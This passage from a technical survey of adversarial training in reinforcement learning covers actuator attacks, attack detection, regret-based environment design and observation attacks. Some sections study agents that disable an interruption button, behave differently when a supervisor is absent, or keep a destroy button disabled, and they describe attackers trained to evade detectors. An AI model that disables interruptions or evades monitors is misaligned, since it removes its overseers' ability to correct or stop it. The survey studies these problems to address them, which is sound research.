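*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) calculates each attack from the agent's own policy, to which the attacker has full access, instead of using a second network. The attack starts with an action drawn from the policy's probability distribution and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that makes it less probable, until the action stops changing. It then limits the total change to the budget and sends the altered command to the engines. Because the attacker does not know the reward function, the method uses an action's low probability under the policy as a proxy for harm.

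The test was Lunar Lander, a simple simulator in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad without wasting fuel. The agent observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and sends two commands between −1 and 1. One controls the main engine, which is off when the command is below zero and runs at 50% to 100% power when it is above zero. The other fires the side engines.

Tan and colleagues compared two budgets of size 1. Under the $\ell_1$ budget, the sizes of the changes to the two commands may add up to at most 1. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, the square root of the sum of their squares may be at most 1. An attacker who changes both commands equally can therefore shift each by up to 0.5 under $\ell_1$ and about 0.71 under $\ell_2$. Both budgets are large, since a shift of 1 can take the main engine from 75% power to off and is five times the biggest change that the noisy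 model allows at $\alpha = 0.1$.

For each budget, seven agents trained for 15,000 episodes under attack at every step. The table gives their average rewards, with standard deviations, next to those of agents that had trained without attacks:

| Budget | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.33 |
| $\ell_1$ | Under attack | 2.21 ± 0.54 | 2.39 ± 0.47 |
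| $\ell_2$ | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.60 ± 1.10 |
| $\ell_2$ | Under attack | 1.74 ± 0.63 | 2.00 ± 0.61 |

On this scale, a reward above 2.5 means the craft landed and shut down its engines. Between 1.0 and 2.5 it landed but left an engine running, and below 1.0 it crashed or flew out of view. The agent therefore usually landed when it was not attacked but often failed to land under the attacks, and adversarial training restored its performance.

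The $\ell_2$ attacks were harder to learn from. Training levelled off after about 9,000 episodes, compared with 4,500 for $\ell_1$, and the finished agents lost some nominal performance. Tan and colleagues attribute this to $\ell_2$ attacks spreading over both commands. A simpler contributing reason may be that $\ell_2$ permits every attack that $\ell_1$ does, and others.

Both groups of adversarially trained agents did better under attack than without one. They had trained with an attack at every step, so they were not used to a spacecraft that carried out their commands unchanged. They may have learned to compensate for the attack and so overcorrected when there was none. If so, mixing undisturbed episodes into the training might recover the lost performance, but Tan and colleagues did not try this. They also tested each agent only against the kind of attack it had trained on and left other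 attacks to future work.

### Detecting an attack and switching policy

Tan and colleagues distinguish robust controllers from resilient ones, which return a system to an acceptable condition after an attack. They doubt that agents based on deep reinforcement learning can recover, because such agents tend to go further astray once they are in an unfamiliar situation. The opposite view is common in network security. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, argue that some attacks will always succeed, because a defender has to cover every weakness while an attacker needs to find only one. They measure resilience by how long recovery takes, how far performance falls in the meantime, and how much of the loss is permanent. Their survey also lists attacks on actuators, the parts of a machine that carry out commands, and defences against those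 attacks as a gap in the research.

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, built an agent with one policy for normal conditions, another for attacks, and a "master" policy that chooses between them. The attacks in this work falsify the agent's observations but don't alter its commands. However, the agent detects attacks from worse-than-expected results, which corrupted commands would also produce.

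The master's only input is the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected. In its simplest form it is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the agent expects from state $s$. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner expects a return of 10 from its present position. It receives a reward of 1 and ends up somewhere with an expected return of 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the advantage is $1 + 4.95 - 10 = -4.05$. A series of such disappointments suggests that something is interfering, and the master can learn to respond by handing control to the attack policy. The developer doesn't need to specify what the attack looks like. But the robot has to suffer some bad results before it can react, and it needs a reward signal that keeps arriving during use and that the attacker cannot falsify.

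Havens and colleagues explain the benefit of separate policies with a simple model of when attacks occur. Let $m$ be the probability that a normal step follows a normal step, and $n$ the probability that a normal step follows an attacked one. Let $V_0$ be the expected return without attacks and $V_1$ the lower return under constant attack. A single policy that learns from everything will underestimate the value of normal conditions by

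$$\frac{(1-m)(V_0 - V_1)}{1-m+n}$$

while a separate policy for normal conditions underestimates it by only $(1-m)(V_0 - V_1)$. With $m = 0.995$ and $n = 0.005$, normal and attacked periods each last 200 steps on average. The single policy's error is then half the gap between $V_0$ and $V_1$, and the separate policy's error is half a percent of it.

The main experiments told the master when an attack was under way, which gave it an unfair advantage. In the case just described, the switching agent obtained 99% of the normal return when tested without attacks, compared with 47% for a single policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. During training, with attacks and exploration, the switching agent obtained 55% and the single policy 24%. When every step had an even chance of being attacked, the single policy did much better, reaching 79% in the undisturbed test against 95% for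 the switching agent, and the two were about equal during training. Attacks that come and go quickly seem to act like noise in a single environment, which one policy can learn to handle.

In another test on InvertedPendulum, the master started with two untrained policies and had to detect the attacks itself. After some initial learning, it almost always chose one policy during attacks and the other during normal periods. This suggests that the master can learn to detect attacks on an easy task, but Havens and colleagues warn that the combined learning process can be unstable.

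On Hopper with strong random noise, the ordinary policy earned more than the switching agent during attacked periods, although it earned significantly less in normal ones. The master again had the correct attack times, so poor detection did not cause the switching agent's lower reward under attack. The attack policy may have done worse because it learns only from attacked steps. Under the typical schedule of 5,000 attacked steps followed by 10,000 normal ones, it would have to learn to hop from a third of the data. The ordinary policy could also use what it learned in normal periods when the noise returned.

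### Disturbances computed from a model

A learned adversary starts untrained and may never find the worst disturbance. A developer who has equations for the robot's motion can calculate it instead. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the disturbances before training begins.

Their method, HJARL, starts with a model $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, which gives the rate at which the state $x$ changes under control $u$ and disturbance $d$. A numerical solver then computes a value function $V(x)$ by treating control as a game in which the controller tries to reach a target and the disturbance tries to prevent it. Where $V$ is negative, a perfect controller can reach the target whatever the disturbance does within its limits. Where $V$ is positive, it has no such guarantee. The worst disturbance in a given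 state is the one that raises $V$ fastest:

$$d^*(x) = \arg\max_{d}\; \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,u,d)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which the controller's position worsens fastest, and $d^*$ pushes the state that way as hard as the limits allow. For a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, the disturbance is a twisting force about each axis and enters the equations linearly, so the worst twist about each axis is always the strongest one permitted, and the gradient determines only its direction. A developer can check that these disturbances are physically possible, which is harder with the output of an adversary network.

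The calculation uses a grid of states, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Current solvers can handle about six, which at 50 grid points per dimension means almost 16 billion points. A full quadrotor model has twelve dimensions. Hu and colleagues kept only the three tilt angles and their rates of change, so the resulting disturbances may be only near the worst case for the full quadrotor.

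They computed 21 value functions, with disturbance limits that rose in equal steps from zero to twice the strength of the quadrotor's own controls. Each training episode used one of them, and the sampling shifted gradually from weak disturbances to strong ones. The agent learned with PPO for ten million steps. The adversary never learns, so the cycling that can affect the alternating loop cannot occur. The drawback is that $d^*$ assumes a perfect opponent, so it exploits the physics of the quadrotor rather than the mistakes of the particular agent in training.

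The finished policies had to keep a simulated quadrotor in the air for up to 1,000 steps while something disturbed two of its control commands. Hu and colleagues compared HJARL with PPO without an adversary, with RARL, and with RAP, a method that trains the agent against several learned adversaries. These are the average numbers of steps before the episode ended:

| Training method | Computed disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbance |
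|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| RARL | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| RAP | 257 | 802 | 675 |
| HJARL | 702 | 901 | 677 |

HJARL's large lead is in the first column, where the test disturbances came from the same 21 value functions it had trained on. Under random disturbances, plain PPO stayed up longest. Under a constant disturbance, HJARL, RAP and PPO were too close to rank, because each figure averages 30 episodes from three seeds and most standard deviations exceed 400 steps. On these numbers, a developer who expected only random faults would have no reason to train with an adversary.

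Hu and colleagues also tried the method on two small wheeled robots, TurtleBots, in an arena two metres square. One robot, the attacker, tried to reach a destination while the other, the defender, tried to catch it. The defender was trained with the attacker as the disturbance. The full value function for both robots would have needed about 120 gigabytes, so the computed attacker used a smaller one that left out the defender, and it simply drove to the goal. Every game began from a position where a defender playing perfectly would have caught the attacker. HJARL's defender caught the computed attacker in six games out of seven, RAP's in five and RARL's in four. When a person steered the attacker, the captures fell to four, three and two. The methods ranked in the same order both times, but each differed from the next by a single game.

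### Attacks the defender has not trained against

A real hacker may not use the attack that the developer simulated. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2025) raises this objection to a secure vehicle controller published in 2023 by other researchers, who trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and then fitted the controller to it. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the controller would handle attacks with a different frequency, strength or pattern, and that defenders rarely know an attacker's methods in full. They did not test the controller against other attacks, so they have not shown that it would fail.

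Results from other systems suggest that the worry is reasonable. In the quadrotor comparison, RARL's agents, which had trained against a learned adversary, did worse than plain PPO under random and constant disturbances. Hu and colleagues suspect that the adversary had overfitted to the training conditions or become stuck on a poor strategy. But a defence fitted to one attacker can still work, as Lee and colleagues found with some of the agents they retrained against a fixed adversary.

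Wang and colleagues' own attackers show how much learned attacks can differ. In a simulator, a car follows a set path while the attacker adds false values $d_k$ to its speed and steering commands $u_k$, so the car executes $u_k + d_k$. The attacker earns reward for pushing the car off its path and escaping detection, and loses reward for using energy. The detector compares the car's estimated position with the position its model predicted and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

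The researchers trained one attacker with PPO and another with SAC, a different learning algorithm, on the same reward. In the longer of two attack scenarios, the results were:

| Attacker | Attacked steps detected | Energy cost | Deviation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.3% | 4,079 | 1,362 |
| SAC | 7.1% | 10,007 | 3,154 |

The deviation cost is a weighted square of the car's distance from its intended state, so the figures are not in metres. The SAC attacker caused more than twice the deviation cost of the PPO attacker while using about two and a half times the energy, and the detector caught it slightly less often. Wang and colleagues prefer the PPO attacker, which trained more stably. A defender who had prepared only for the PPO attacker would face a much stronger attack from someone who used SAC.

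The low detection rates are also a problem for any defence that waits for an alarm before switching policy. Havens and colleagues' detector might do better because it monitors reward, and a car that has left its path earns less. They argue that an attacker could fool the detector only by repeatedly leading the agent into situations where it already expected an equally bad reward, which would be difficult to compute and perhaps impossible. But they tested only random noise and fixed biases, not attackers like Wang and colleagues', which learned to evade a detector because they were rewarded for it.

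## Harmful and benign intruders

Wang and colleagues' two attackers learned different ways to reach the same goal. Intruders with the same means can also have different goals. In Schott and colleagues' formal model, the adversary has its own reward function, so a developer can turn a saboteur into a helper by changing only that function.

Reinforcement learning researchers more often classify adversaries by what they can alter and how much they know than by the borrowed labels "black-hat" and "white-hat", which are not standard in the field. Work on benign intruders goes under other names, such as environment design, which includes building tests the agent can pass, and safe interruptibility, which concerns agents that let people override them.

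### A route past the stairs

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can return to its dock by two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10, but one step of it runs along the top of the stairs. The other route has walls on both sides and gives a reward of 8. Falling down the stairs gives a reward of −10 and ends the trip. At the exposed step, an intruder replaces the robot's move with probability $p$, as in the probabilistic model of Tessler and colleagues.

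A random intruder picks one of four directions. One leads down the stairs, and the other three cost the robot nothing. The short route is then worth

$$(1-p)\times 10 + p\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times(-10)\right) = 10 - 5p$$

A black-hat intruder always picks the stairs, which makes the route worth $10 - 20p$. A helpful override always picks the safe move, so the route is still worth 10. With $p = 0.2$, the three intruders have these effects:

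| Intruder | Value of short route | Falls per 100 trips on it | Better route | Walled route wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 | 5 | Short | $p > 0.4$ |
| Black-hat | 6 | 20 | Walled | $p > 0.1$ |
| Helpful | 10 | 0 | Short | Never |

At this value of $p$, the robot learns to take the walled route only with black-hat training. The random intruder would have to control the exposed step on 80% of trips to cause as many falls as the black-hat intruder.

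Whether the robot should learn to avoid the stairs depends on who will be in the house. Taking the walled route gives up 2 points on every trip if nobody interferes. But if a black-hat intruder appears on a fifth of trips, the short route averages 6 points, 2 fewer than the walled route's 8. The intruder's intent matters less when a single mistake is disastrous. If the reward for a fall were −100, even the random intruder would reduce the short route's value to 4.5 at $p = 0.2$, and the robot would learn to avoid the stairs without ever training against a malicious intruder.

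Real intruders may also be a mixture. For example, a parent might often guide the robot past the stairs, while a teenager sometimes steers it down them for fun. If a share $q$ of the intrusions is black-hat and the rest are helpful, the short route is worth $10 - 20pq$, so the walled route is better when $pq > 0.1$. With $p = 0.2$, this happens once more than half of the intrusions are black-hat. The short route is always better if $p$ is below 0.1, even when every intrusion is black-hat.

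### Friends and foes

The robot in this example cannot tell who is interfering, so it learns the average effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test, called friend or foe, in which the agent has to respond differently to different intentions. The test takes place in a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the white room, the reward's location is random.

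The friend and the foe predict the agent's choice in the same way and differ only in what they do with the prediction. An agent that always opens the same box will soon find the reward every time in the green room and never in the red one. An agent that tosses a coin will find it half the time in either room. If the agent could not tell the two rooms apart, always opening the same box would earn more on average whenever a friend was more likely than a foe. A max-min agent would still toss the coin, so it would miss half the reward in the friend's room.

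Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on all their gridworlds. A2C is on-policy, while Rainbow is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. They trained each algorithm for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms struggled to reach the maximum return on the robustness problems, which include friend-or-foe.

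The friend-or-foe test examines only part of the problem of intent. The rooms have different colours, and the researchers trained an agent separately in each one to see whether one algorithm could learn all three strategies. An agent that had to judge from a stranger's behaviour whether to trust it would face a harder task, especially if a foe could behave like a friend for a while.

### Tests that leave the task achievable

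Someone who disrupts a robot may still want it to succeed. In 2019 USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, reported that training with a human adversary significantly improved a robot's grasp of objects in a simulated manipulation task. A person in that role can tell when a challenge has become pointless, whereas a program that minimises the agent's return will make the task impossible if it can.

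Suppose an adversary can prepare the house before each trip, and the robot currently always takes the short route. The adversary can choose from three environments:

| Environment | Short route pays | Walled route pays | Best return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wet floor by the stairs (half of trips end in a fall) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
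| Both routes end in a fall | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return always picks the third environment. The robot's choices then all have the same result, as they did with the adversary that could rewire the wheels, so the robot can learn nothing and its policies all score the same under max-min.

An adversary that maximises regret picks the wet floor, where the robot earned 0 but could have earned 8. If the robot responds by taking the walled route everywhere, its regret drops to 0 on the wet floor but becomes 2 on the dry floor, so the adversary goes back to dry floors. A robot that can see the floor can learn to check it before choosing a route, which brings its regret to 0 in all three environments.

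If the robot cannot see the floor, it has to compromise. Taking the short route with probability $x$ gives a regret of $2(1-x)$ on the dry floor and $8x$ on the wet one. The larger regret is smallest at $x = 0.2$, where both are 1.6. Max-min would always choose the walled route, even with the impossible environment removed, and would have a regret of 2 on the dry floor. Minimising the largest regret makes the robot slightly more willing to take the short route, because regret also includes missed opportunities.

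Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which developers rarely do. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three learners together. An adversary designs an environment, and two agents then attempt it separately. One is the protagonist, which the developer wants to train, and the other is the antagonist. The estimated regret is

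$$\text{regret} \approx \text{antagonist's return} - \text{protagonist's return}$$

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail. If agents get less reward for slower solutions, the adversary does best with an environment that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist can't solve. It therefore tends to look for the easiest tasks that the protagonist still fails, and these become harder as the protagonist improves. In the researchers' maze experiments, protagonists trained this way did better in difficult, unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against an adversary that minimised their return.

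The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents keep falling on the wet floor because neither has discovered the walled route, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary abandons an environment they could have learned from. A developer who can list the impossible environments in advance can delete them instead of relying on regret to avoid them. Without the third row of the table, an adversary that minimised return would also choose the wet floor. Regret is more useful when the adversary builds environments from many small parts and nobody can check every combination. Reward-preserving attacks apply a similar idea within an episode by leaving the agent a share of the reward it could have earned.

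### Helpers and reliance

A helpful override seems harmless in the route example because the robot never falls on its own. Suppose instead that its wheels slip at the exposed step and send it over the edge on 15% of trips. On its own, the robot earns an average of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 10 = 7$ on the short route, so the walled route, which earns 8, is better.

Suppose a helper catches 80% of the slips during training. Only 3% of trips then end in a fall, and the short route's average return rises to $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 10 = 9.4$, so the robot learns to take it. When the helper leaves, the robot's average return drops to 7, one point less than it would have earned on the walled route. The helper also hides much of the evidence that the short route is risky, since the robot sees three falls in a hundred training trips instead of fifteen.

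Even a helper that catches just over a third of the slips makes the short route look better. Relying on the helper is sometimes the right choice. If the helper is present on a share $h$ of trips, the short route is worth $7 + 2.4h$, which exceeds 8 once $h$ is above about 42%. A robot that will have a helper on most of its trips should therefore take the short route. Reliance causes trouble when the helper's presence differs between training and use.

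One remedy is to let the helper come and go during training and let the robot observe whether help is available. It can then learn to take the short route when the helper is there and the walled route otherwise. Another is to record each rescue as a fall. The helper would still prevent damage, but the robot would receive −10 for every slip, caught or not, and would learn the value of 7 that applies when it is alone. Leike and colleagues mention a related proposal for interruptions in general, which is to continue the episode in simulation after a person steps in, so that the agent's data include what might have happened without the interruption.

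Letting an agent observe who is present has a drawback, as another of their gridworlds illustrates. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. It loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and none otherwise. The designers want it to take the long path every time, but the visible reward favours the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent. They compare this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

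The vacuum cleaner should change its route when its helper leaves, because the helper affects what actually happens at the top of the stairs. The agent in the gridworld should keep to its path when its supervisor leaves, since the supervisor's presence changes only the penalty and crossing the tile is equally undesirable either way. The agent cannot tell from its reward which of these situations it is in, so the developer has to make the distinction. Leike and colleagues measured the intended behaviour with a second score, hidden from the agent. On the problems where this score differs from the reward, A2C and Rainbow generally learned to maximise the reward and did poorly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm has a mechanism to account for the hidden score.

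### Interruptions that the agent should accept

A person may have good reason to take control of an agent even if this lowers its reward, for example to stop a robot before it hits someone. An agent trained only to maximise reward has no incentive to treat this differently from sabotage.

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this case too. The agent works in a warehouse and must pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point with every step. On one tile in the corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can first make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this gridworld, the direct route takes eight steps and the detour takes twelve.

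The agent has a strong incentive to press the button. An uninterrupted agent on the direct route earns $50 - 8 = 42$, but with the original limit of 100 steps, an interrupted agent ends with about −100, so the direct route averages about −29. Pressing the button guarantees $50 - 12 = 38$. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38. The aim is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

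Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study a version of the problem in which the person overrides the agent's action instead of freezing the agent in place. As Leike and colleagues summarise the result, some learning algorithms are safely interruptible in this setting and others are not. The difference lies in how an algorithm estimates the value of an action from what follows it. Two standard algorithms move their estimates towards these targets:

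$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ there. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the best action available in the next state. Sarsa, which is on-policy, uses the action actually taken there, even if somebody else chose it.

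In another version of the vacuum cleaner example, the wheels don't slip, but a person halts the robot at the top of the stairs on half of its trips because someone is coming up. A halted trip gives no reward. Ignoring discounting, Sarsa values the short route at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ and switches to the walled route. In effect, the robot has learned to avoid the person who interrupts it. Q-learning assigns a value of 0 to halting and 10 to moving on. It uses the higher value, so the interruptions do not affect its choice of route. Orseau and Armstrong also found that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy algorithms safely interruptible.

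The same indifference is a weakness against a hostile (black-hat) intruder. If the intruder sends the robot down the stairs on 20% of trips, Sarsa values the short route at 6 and learns to avoid it. Q-learning attributes each fall to the move that caused it, which the robot would never choose itself. It therefore still values the short route at 10, and the robot keeps taking that route and falling.

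This result depends on the training data recording the move the robot executed. If the data instead record the move it intended, the falls count against that move and Q-learning also arrives at 6. In a simulator, the developer knows which intruders are hostile, so it should in principle be possible to record the executed move for benign interruptions and the intended move for hostile ones. The agent would then learn to guard against sabotage without learning to avoid its supervisors.

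A fourth gridworld shows the weakness without a malicious intruder. The agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it takes random actions 90% of the time, much as if a random intruder had seized control. Off-policy algorithms value the whisky as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. On-policy algorithms learn from the random actions that follow and avoid the flask. Leike and colleagues had to switch off Rainbow's use of several consecutive steps at once in learning, because it made the algorithm partly on-policy and the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reports that walking around the flask earns 44 points, while drinking from it typically leaves the agent with about 1.

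Rewarding an agent for accepting interruptions can make it seek them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests this in a gridworld where an agent earns reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The agent should pick fruit as if there were no updates, and accept any update that arrives. When given a large reward for being updated, it often ignored ripe fruit next to it and headed for supervised fruit. The paper's method, which changes the agent's goal so that it accepts updates, came closest to the intended behaviour, though the large reward performed comparably overall.

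An agent that defends a system has to accept its owner's overrides while resisting an attacker's. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) notes that most work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, considers a single agent. It analyses a game, motivated by computer security, in which only the defender has to be corrigible. Its approach keeps the agent uncertain about its true goal, which gives the agent a reason to defer to a human who knows more.

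### A system that assumes it may turn against people

People can also come to rely on an AI system, as the vacuum cleaner relied on its helper. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that the system should assume, whenever it plans, that it may at some point start acting at random or even try to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to prefer kinds of help that people could keep using without it.

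The proposal is an addition to a larger scheme, in which an AI system, which they call a robot, tries to increase people's power without guessing what they want. A person's power is roughly the number of goals the person could reach, measured in bits:

$$W = \log_2 X, \qquad X = \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

$V(g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted to. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable options. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has $X = 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, which is zero bits.

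Suppose a household robot can help a person in one of two ways. It can open doors on request, which gives the person access to eight rooms while the robot works but only one if it stops. Or it can hand over the keys to four rooms, and the person keeps those keys whatever happens. In a simple version of the scheme, with one person and the remaining exponents set to 1, the robot's reward at each step is $-1/X$, which is −0.125 for eight rooms, −0.25 for four and −1 for one.

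With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that expects to work forever scores −12.5 for opening the doors itself and −25 for handing over the keys, so it keeps the keys and makes the person dependent on it. If it assumes a 2% chance per step of breaking down permanently, opening the doors itself scores about −71 and handing over the keys still scores −25, so it hands them over. In this example, any assumed failure rate above about 0.17% per step changes the robot's choice.

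The paper's supplement describes two versions of the assumption. In one, the robot may become "defunct" and do nothing, either temporarily or permanently. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rate greater than one minus the discount factor, which would be more than 1% per step here. In the other version, the robot may become permanently "corrupted". Its reward then changes sign, so in the planning model it works to reduce people's power. The long-term score changes sign again at the moment of corruption, so the healthy robot counts the corrupted robot's successes as losses. The supplement does not work out the version in which the robot acts at random.

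Both versions wrap the robot's model of the world in a second model that adds the possible failure. A robot trained on episodes simulated with the wrapped model would therefore experience some in which it had broken down or turned hostile. The intruder in these episodes is the robot's future self, with all of the robot's abilities and access. The corrupted version should give the robot the strongest reason to hand over the keys, because if it still controlled the doors once corrupted, it could lock the person in.

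Neither version has any experimental support yet. The paper's one experiment used a small gridworld in which a locked door separated a person from possible goals. In all five training runs, the robot learned, without knowing the person's goal, to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But the simulation did not include the possibility of the robot failing or becoming corrupted. Heitzig and Potham (2026) repeat the proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, again without testing it, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

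Heitzig and Potham's scheme could also lead a robot to resist a benign interruption. They analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In a typical case, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, a person's score is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without, and a working pause button adds 1. The robot then keeps the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. If it expects more frequent pauses, it disables the button for the person's supposed benefit. If the robot assumed that it might become corrupted, it could have a reason to leave both buttons working, since people would need them most after it had turned against them, but Heitzig and Potham do not analyse the buttons and possible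 corruption together.

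## False observations and altered surroundings

An attacker can take over a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at the top of the stairs. An attacker can also leave the robot in control of its movements but feed it a false camera image, or rearrange the house so that its usual policy no longer works.

### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* sets out a mathematical model of false observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP: for each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of the states that the adversary may show the agent instead. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks a member of this set, and each step then runs as follows:

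$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot\,|\,s_t, a_t)$$

The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. Suppose the stairs are 40 centimetres away and $B(s)$ allows errors of up to 10 centimetres. The adversary can report any distance from 30 to 50 centimetres, but the true distance is still 40.

This adversary picks whichever false state does the most harm. A partially observable MDP does not cover this case, because its observation function assigns a fixed probability to each observation. The model of this adversary assumes that it follows an unchanging rule that depends only on the current state. Under these assumptions, finding the worst adversary for a finished policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so a developer can train a second agent to solve it.

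### Why the latest observation may not be enough

Suppose the stairs are immediately to the robot's left or right, and it has to turn the other way. The adversary can make either situation look like the other. These are the robot's chances of avoiding a fall:

| Policy | Stairs on the left | Stairs on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away from where the stairs appear | 0% | 0% |
| Always turn right | 100% | 0% |
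| Always turn left | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

The policy in the top row would never fall without an adversary, but with one it always falls, and tossing a coin is better. No policy that relies only on the current observation, whether in the table or not, can be best in both situations, because raising the chance on one side lowers it on the other. The state-adversarial paper uses a three-state example to prove that this can happen. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, by contrast, always has a policy that is best in every state and needs neither memory nor randomness.

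A robot with memory can sometimes use earlier observations to correct a false one. If it remembers passing the stairs on its right and then turning around, it can work out that they are now on its left, whatever the camera shows. This works only if the adversary did not falsify the earlier observations too, and the proof does not show that memory always restores a best policy. Memory helped the agents that trained against a learned adversary in the Hopper experiments described earlier.

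### Keeping the action steady

The state-adversarial paper also proves a limit on the damage that false observations can do:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's expected return without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi$ is its expected return under the worst adversary. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The constant $\alpha$ is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the size of the largest reward. If the policy would act almost the same in every state the adversary can show it, the adversary can lower its expected return only slightly.

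This suggests penalising the policy during training for acting differently in $s$ and in nearby states, a defence that needs no trained adversary. The limit is very loose as a guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 100, but $\alpha$ is about 19,800, so the limit is useful only if the distance is below about half a percent.

The penalty can still help in practice. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for controllers trained to respect safety limits. A penalty of this type lowered the safety cost under attack, while the version of adversarial training tested gave inconsistent protection.

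However, a steady policy can still be dangerous. A robot that drives along the edge of the stairs can fall after a tiny steering error, so learning another route may be safer than steering more steadily on this one. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, using the example of an agent whose path home passes close to a bomb.

### Training an attacker or estimating the worst case

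An agent can learn safer routes by training against an adversary that plans ahead. ATLA, the method used to train the Hopper agents with memory, alternates between training the agent and training such an adversary. The adversary needs its own training episodes, and its learning problem can be harder than the agent's.

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR, estimates the worst-case return without an adversary, using episodes the agent has already gathered. For each state in those episodes, it passes the upper and lower limits of the observation through the network layer by layer to calculate which actions a false observation could cause the policy to take. For example, a distance between 30 and 50 centimetres might allow any steering command from −0.2 to 0.4.

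A second critic then learns the worst-case value $\underline{Q}$ by moving its estimates towards this target:

$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

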